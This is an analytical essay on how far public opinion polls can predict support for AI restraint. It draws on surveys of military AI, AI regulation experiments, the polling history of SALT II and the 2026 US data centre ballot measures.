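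Now suppose the pollster adds that inspectors would have access to Chinese data centres. The engineer's distrust of China no longer determines her answer. If she thinks inspectors would catch any cheating, she might support the treaty as a way to restrain a government she distrusts. If she thinks China would fool the inspectors, she still says "no". To get from her values to an answer, she needs a belief about how well inspections work. She may have to invent that belief on the spot, so her answer could change from one interview to the next even if her opinion of China stayed the same.

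Many people also have more than one relevant value. Using Chicago Council surveys from 1974 to 1986, Eugene Wittkopf found that it took two scales to describe Americans' views on foreign policy. One measures support for using military strength abroad and the other support for cooperating with other countries. People can be high or low on either, which gives four types. They might answer two questions about AI as follows:

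| Type | Military strength | Cooperation | Treaty with China limiting AI | More military AI to stay ahead of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-liner | For | Against | No | Yes |
| Accommodationist | Against | For | Yes | No |
| Internationalist | For | For | Yes | Yes |
| Isolationist | Against | Against | No | No |

If the four types were equally common, answers to the two questions would be uncorrelated, and Zhang and Dafoe found them to be nearly so. The public would look confused even though everyone was answering from a settled outlook.

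### Military AI in nine countries

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how well such outlooks predict opinions on AI. They asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Germany, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

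The survey also measured people's general views, again on scales from 1 to 7. It asked about the benefits and risks of AI, the use of military force, the international order, and whether machines should ever make decisions about life and death. It also asked how far people trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. The table shows how much support changed with each one-point increase in a view, with the others held constant:

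| General view | Average of all six uses | Fully autonomous defence system |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings benefits | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Military force can be right (hawkishness) | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| AI brings risks | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| The international order works | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Major powers are trustworthy | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Machines should not decide to kill | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Variation explained, with age, sex and education | 39% | 25% |

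The best predictor of support for military AI was, by far, how beneficial people thought AI was. The questions on benefits covered topics like economic growth and government planning, not war. Someone who gave AI's benefits the highest score would score 2.7 points (6 × 0.45) higher on support for its military uses than someone who gave them the lowest. The equivalent difference for hawkishness was about 1 point. People seem to have judged military AI mostly as another kind of AI, which fits a network of attitudes better than a strict hierarchy with beliefs about war and foreigners at the top.

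Trust in China made almost no difference to people's answers in any of the nine countries, even Taiwan. This counts against the idea that the engineer's distrust decides her views on AI. But the six questions didn't mention China, so people had little reason to think of it. A question about a treaty with China would bring distrust to mind much more directly. Distrust of China may also make people more hawkish, and that part of its effect would then appear in the model as an effect of hawkishness.

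People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. The researchers suggest that some of these people thought their country needed such a dangerous technology because its enemies would have it. If so, fear of AI could lead some people to support a treaty and others an arms race.

A habit of choosing high numbers could also explain the result. In Taiwan, people gave an average of 5.31 to the statement that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. They gave 5.48 to the statement that military force is never justified. If everyone had treated these as opposites, the two averages would have added up to about 8, not 10.8. Some people may have had self-defence in mind for one statement and aggression for the other. But others probably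 agreed with both out of habit, and the same habit would make them rate AI's risks and its military uses highly.

Even support for a principle that seems to settle the question only weakly predicted people's answers. Americans' average agreement with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05, but they rated the fully autonomous defence system 4.31 on average, slightly on the "appropriate" side of the midpoint. Across the nine countries, the people most opposed to letting machines decide to kill rated this system only about 0.8 points lower (6 × 0.13) than the people least opposed, other things being equal. Perhaps the word "defence" reassured respondents, or they didn't connect the system with the principle.

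### How much stability could values produce?

The share of variation in people's answers that general views explain gives a rough idea of how stable those answers would be. If everyone's general views stayed the same and the rest of each answer were random, the correlation between answers in two interviews would equal that share. It would be 0.39 for the average of the six military uses and 0.25 for the single question on the autonomous system.

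The second figure is just below the range in Converse's panel. General views could therefore account for a good part of the stability researchers usually find, but they wouldn't make anyone's answers look firm. The true correlations could be higher, because some of the unexplained variation must come from lasting opinions that the survey didn't measure.

Respondents' habit of choosing high numbers makes their general views seem to predict their answers better than they do. Removing careless respondents has the same effect, since they may be the people most likely to have no opinion. Jungherr and colleagues excluded 1,388 people for rushing or giving the same answer throughout, and another 241 for failing attention checks.

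Many others declined to answer. The share of "cannot assess" answers ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. People who objected more strongly to machines deciding to kill were more likely to rate none of the six uses, so some of those who declined did have relevant principles. They may have disliked the whole subject, or not known how to apply their principle to satellite images and evacuation routes.

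### Choosing between rules for AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to asking about a treaty. In December 2025, it surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. It first asked whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences were, and whether people's own country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. People then saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

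People's general views mostly predicted their choices. Those who thought AI was risky or unpredictable preferred safety by a wider margin than others did. Those who favoured international cooperation preferred international rules. People who put sovereignty first might have been expected to prefer national rules, but they had almost no preference between national and international ones. Left–right views made little difference. Similarly, Hurwitz and Peffley started from earlier findings that ideology, party and class didn't organise people's thinking on foreign policy.

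Asking about values first may have strengthened these links. Someone who has just endorsed international cooperation might choose international rules to be consistent, or because cooperation is still on their mind. Asking a random half of the sample about their values after the choices would have shown how much the order mattered.

The average preferences were mostly modest. A safety proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to win than an innovation proposal. That figure includes the roughly 43 percent of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, respondents chose safety about 61 percent of the time. In the equivalent comparison, they chose international rules only about 53 percent of the time, or 54 percent for military AI.

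The three features together explain less than 2 percent of the variation in people's choices. People may still have had strong preferences, because preferences in opposite directions would cancel out. But even in a model of how strongly people wanted AI regulated, their views and backgrounds explained only 15 percent of the variation. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw it as an opportunity. The model left out support for international cooperation, which correlated at 0.23 with support for regulation.

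### Do random errors cancel out?

Page and Shapiro had another defence of public opinion, which doesn't require individuals' answers to be steady. On a given day, a person who leans toward a treaty may say "no" and someone who leans against it may say "yes". They argued that these errors cancel out in a large sample, so the total reflects what the public really prefers.

The argument also offers some protection against people with no opinion. Suppose 40 percent of the public have an opinion on a treaty and 70 percent of them support it. If everyone else answers by tossing a coin, the poll will show:

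(0.40 × 0.70) + (0.60 × 0.50) = 0.58

The coin tosses make the majority look smaller, but they don't reverse it. Luck in the tosses would rarely move the total by more than 2.4 points in a sample of 1,000, or 0.8 points in a sample of 10,000.

But the errors cancel only if they are random. Suppose that just 35 percent of those with an opinion support the treaty, and that the question's pleasant wording leads 75 percent of the others to say "yes":

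(0.40 × 0.35) + (0.60 × 0.75) = 0.59

The two polls look the same, although people with opinions favour the treaty by more than two to one in one poll and oppose it by nearly two to one in the other. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction.

Both random noise and systematic bias appear in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Excluding them made the average preferences slightly stronger, which suggests that they mostly added random noise. Respondents also chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8 percent of the time. Being listed first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 11.6 percentage points, almost as much as aiming at safety and about four times as much as being international. The study randomised the proposals, so this bias didn't affect its results. In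 an ordinary poll, everyone reads the same question about a pause "until safety is proven", so the bias from that wording stays in the results.

If pollsters repeat a question whose wording favors a treaty, the same bias can keep the totals steady, so Page and Shapiro's steady totals aren't strong evidence of steady opinions. The way opinion responded to events is better evidence, but it doesn't show that most people had opinions. A sensible shift of 10 points requires only 10 people in 100 to respond to events, and the other 90 could still be answering at random. Very high turnover among individuals is therefore possible even when changes in the totals make sense, though Holsti thought such changes made it unlikely.

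### When two values conflict

Values can predict which way someone will lean on an AI treaty if the question clearly brings one value to mind and people agree on the relevant facts. They don't predict well how strongly the person will feel. In the seven-country experiment, people also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Safety proposals scored only 0.22 points higher than innovation proposals, and international proposals scored 0.06 points higher than national ones. Preferences this slight could determine how someone answers a survey without affecting how they vote.

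Values also fail to predict an answer when two of them conflict. The internationalist in Wittkopf's scheme wants both a strong military and cooperation with other countries, and can say "yes" to both an AI treaty and more military AI when a pollster asks about them separately. But if the treaty would ban the weapons that keep America ahead, that person has to choose between the two goals. Unless they have already decided which matters more, their answer could depend on whether the pollster mentions the danger of war or of falling behind, even if their values haven't changed in thirty years.

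## How far can polls predict support for restraint?

Suppose a poll finds that 60 percent of Americans want an AI treaty. A reader could use that figure to predict next month's result on the same question, opinion once there is a real treaty to argue about, people's votes, or their leaders' decisions. Different weaknesses spoil these predictions:

| Prediction | What does most damage | What does less damage |
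|---|---|---|
| The same question next month | New wording, or a campaign that starts in the meantime | People switching sides in both directions |
| Opinion during a real treaty debate | A question that leaves out costs and details | A small undecided share |
| Votes | Low salience and party loyalty | An error of a few points |
| Leaders' decisions | Leaders' own aims, and their guesses about future opinion | The wording of any one poll |

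People without opinions do little harm to a forecast of next month's poll, because they will probably give much the same answers if the wording stays the same. But they could stop supporting an AI treaty once somebody tells them its drawbacks.

### SALT II

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty that set equal limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate never ratified it. Like an AI treaty, it was technical, remote from daily life, and dependent on a rival whom many Americans distrusted.

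Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, collected the polls. In 1977 about a third of Americans had never heard of SALT. In January 1979 a substantial majority didn't know which countries were taking part in the talks. Yet in Harris polls from 1977 to 1979, between 67 and 80 percent favoured an agreement. In 1979 NBC News and the Associated Press asked three times about "this new SALT agreement":

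| 1979 | In favour | Opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| July | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| September | 43% | 50% | 7% |

Between April and September, at least 40 percent of the treaty's supporters (29 ÷ 72) stopped supporting it. The small undecided share in April had made the result look safe, because support would have stayed at 72 percent even if everyone who was unsure had turned against the treaty. The loss is close to the 38 percent of people who, on average, give up their first answer when a pollster presents a counterargument. The match may be a coincidence, since the public heard months of argument on both sides, but it suggests that presenting a counterargument in an interview can help predict how support will hold up in a real debate.

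Gallup separated out the people it considered informed about the treaty. Its figures must be shares of the whole sample, because they add up to much less than 100:

| Informed and... | March 1979 | March 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 27% | 26% |
| Opposed | 9% | 26% |
| No opinion | 9% | 9% |
| All informed people | 45% | 61% |

The informed share of the public grew by 16 points and informed opposition by 17, while informed support hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that most early informed supporters kept their view, while people who began to follow the debate later opposed the treaty. Gallup's totals can't confirm this, because they would look the same if some supporters had switched sides and newcomers had replaced them. But if only about 27 percent of the public were both informed and in favour in March, most of the 72 percent who said "yes" in April probably knew very little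 about the treaty.

Some people who turned against the SALT II treaty already had an opinion. In July 1978, more Americans thought their country needed to be as strong as the Soviet Union than thought it needed to be stronger. By October 1979, 49 percent wanted it to be stronger and 43 percent were content with equality. The treaty set equal limits, which suited the earlier view better. Opponents such as Senator Henry Jackson and the Committee on the Present Danger also warned that America was falling behind. In *The United States and SALT* (1979), one critic objected that the treaty "only appears to be equal". The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances in the Senate, but the invasion came in December 1979, after most of the fall in support.

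Through all this, Americans continued to support arms control in general. In late 1980, 83 percent said it was vital for the two countries to agree on limiting nuclear arms. Soon after that year's election, 64 percent agreed with President-elect Ronald Reagan that SALT II should be scrapped and talks started again. If the samples were comparable, at least 47 percent of the public held both views (83 + 64 − 100). A pollster who asked only about the principle would have had no warning that most people would reject the treaty.

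Even with polls on SALT II, it would have been hard to predict what Reagan would do. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, both Carter and Reagan agreed to keep to the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did. The treaty lost its majority and never came into force, but it restrained both countries for some years.

### Does shallow support melt or wait?

SALT II could be read as a sign that majorities for AI limits would shrink under opposition, but Platt blamed President Jimmy Carter's officials, who presented the treaty as a modest step towards something better. He thought this drew attention to its shortcomings and put off senators who wanted deeper cuts. A bolder campaign, he argued, could have turned the public's general support into pressure on the Senate, and he pointed to President Nixon's success with SALT I in 1972. But Nixon may have had an easier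 job, since Soviet forces grew a good deal between the two treaties.

Leaders matter because they supply the considerations that people use when an issue becomes contested. According to Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, people who follow politics hear leaders' arguments, accept the ones from leaders they trust, and draw on them when they answer polls. Over time they come to hold whole packages of positions. Among well-informed voters in 2008, 89 percent of those who wanted to stay in Iraq didn't support government action on global warming, compared with 37 percent of those who wanted to pull out. Shared values could produce the same pattern, as Zaller concedes, but it is hard to see what value connects the two issues. If a president warned that China would cheat on an AI treaty, many of that president's supporters would have a new reason to oppose it.

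The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found strong evidence that presidents and candidates can change their followers' opinions, but that these opinions have little effect on how people vote. In Zaller's summary, partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". A president whose position on an AI treaty is unpopular in polls might therefore lose few votes over it.

Broad, shallow approval may leave leaders free to act, but it also leaves them free to do nothing, since voters who barely care about AI won't punish inaction either. Well-funded groups may then have more influence than the majority. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors, launched with about $100 million in announced backing.

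Leaders also have to guess what voters will feel later. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinions" for opinions that polls may not show but that could emerge and become important. Zaller's example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls didn't show that voters felt so strongly, but Kennedy acted as if they did, and Zaller thinks he may have been right. A president today might fear being blamed for losing the AI lead to China, no matter how many people tell pollsters they want a slowdown.

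Jain and his colleagues expect a crisis to turn vague worry about AI into a political force. That is plausible, but not every crisis would increase support for restraint. An accident at an American laboratory might build support for a treaty, while a Chinese cyberattack carried out with AI might destroy it, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did to support for SALT II. Jain also said that anyone who claims to know the political implications of AI is lying.

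### Data centres on the ballot

The November 2026 midterm elections were a different kind of test, because Americans voted directly on local data centres. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) describes a June poll in which opponents outnumbered supporters but few people said they knew a lot about the subject. In October, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63 percent of voters didn't want a data centre nearby and 13 percent would support one.

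Voters also opposed data centres in local elections. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) tracked 47 local measures in ten states. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them and received 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. In the October poll, 83 percent of people who took a side were opposed (63 ÷ 76), so a forecast based on that poll would have picked the winning side but overestimated its share of the vote. The comparison is rough, because towns that put data centres on the ballot aren't typical. A better test would compare an early poll of each town with its vote.

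Most of these voters evidently knew which outcome they wanted and weren't just voting "yes" out of a habit of agreeing. In the 13 votes where "yes" meant allowing a data centre, voters rejected it every time. Where "yes" meant a ban or a pause, the restrictive side averaged between 71 and 78 percent, depending on the type of measure.

So low knowledge doesn't always mean that support will fade. But an AI treaty affects people's homes much less directly than a nearby data centre does. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, while 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Leaders' views may also matter more on remote questions. Among supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent wanted a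 pause, which fits Trump's position. Trump has also promoted data centres, yet only 29 percent of the same group would support one within ten miles of their home.

The wording of the measures also mattered. The restrictive side averaged 76 percent when the ballot included the words "data center" and 64 percent when it didn't. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. An AI treaty would consist largely of rules like this, about inspections, reports and thresholds. Voters who like the idea of restraint may be much less supportive of the procedures that would enforce it.

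### Did AI change anyone's vote?

The polls seem to disagree about whether data centres affected the races for Congress:

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, in Lundry | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll, in Lundry | AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, in Lundry | Data centres were their most important issue | 3% |
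| Cygnal, in Mills | AI drove their vote | 1% |

TrueDot.ai ran an experiment that explains some of the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said "yes". In that half, 33 percent reported any influence. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the wording of the question implies that it did.

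Four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that opposition to data centres and the Democratic victory were related. Most opponents did vote for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but they could have done so without the issue changing any votes. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. If the parties were the same size, Democrats would make up 58 percent of the opponents from the two parties (87 ÷ 149) because a larger share of them opposed data centres. Most Republicans who opposed data centres still voted Republican.

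Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that the issue no longer set Democrats apart, because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too. Some campaigns may also have tried such advertisements in races they were already losing. An issue can still matter in a close race if it moves only a few voters, because the margin changes by 6 points when 3 percent of voters switch from one party to the other.

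The clearest effect was on politicians. Mills reports an adviser's observation that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. The Texas governor lost. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Voters also seem willing to let politicians go further. In Cygnal's poll, where only 1 percent said AI had driven their vote, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

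### Reading a new poll

These cases suggest five checks for any new poll on AI restraint:

1. Find the share with no opinion, and work out how high or low support could be if all of them took the same side. A small share is reassuring only if the poll made "not sure" easy to choose.
2. See whether the question names a cost. If it doesn't, opponents will name one later.
3. Check what the question assumes about China or other rivals. Support for a treaty that everyone obeys may not extend to one that China might break.
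4. Find out who paid for the poll and what people heard before answering. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot.ai survey that ranked data centres 14th of 15 issues. A climate group, Climate Power, released the exit poll in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), which gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue in battleground areas. Both results could be accurate, because voters can prefer one party on an issue that ranks near the bottom of their concerns. An opponent of SALT II complained in *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II* that Harris had explained détente to people before finding 71 to 15 percent in favour of it.
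5. Look for the same result in polls with different wordings and sponsors, and trust the part that recurs.

Bryson Gillette's September 2026 poll, in which 58 percent of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, is a recent example, although it didn't ask about a treaty. According to Mousicos, the poll defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The other 42 percent could be supporters, undecided, or a mixture. As reported, the question didn't mention downsides, such as delayed medical discoveries, or what China would do. Bryson Gillette published the results itself, but had earlier polled for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban. Other polls also show a lean towards caution, but they don't show a preference for a ban, since few people chose one when the AI Policy Institute offered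 safety standards as an alternative.

If Bryson Gillette repeated the question a month later and nothing important had happened, chance alone could put the result anywhere from about 54 to 62 percent. Predicting support for an actual treaty against superintelligence is much harder. Suppose the 58 percent all supported it at first, and it then lost supporters at the same rate as SALT II did between April and September 1979:

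58 × (1 − 0.40) = 35

A fall that large isn't certain. The treaty to ban autonomous weapons kept 74 percent support among people who had just read that other countries might cheat. A reasonable forecast is therefore that support for a superintelligence treaty that China had agreed to sign would be between 35 and 60 percent after a few months of debate. Support could fall below that range if China refused to sign, or rise above it after a serious AI accident.
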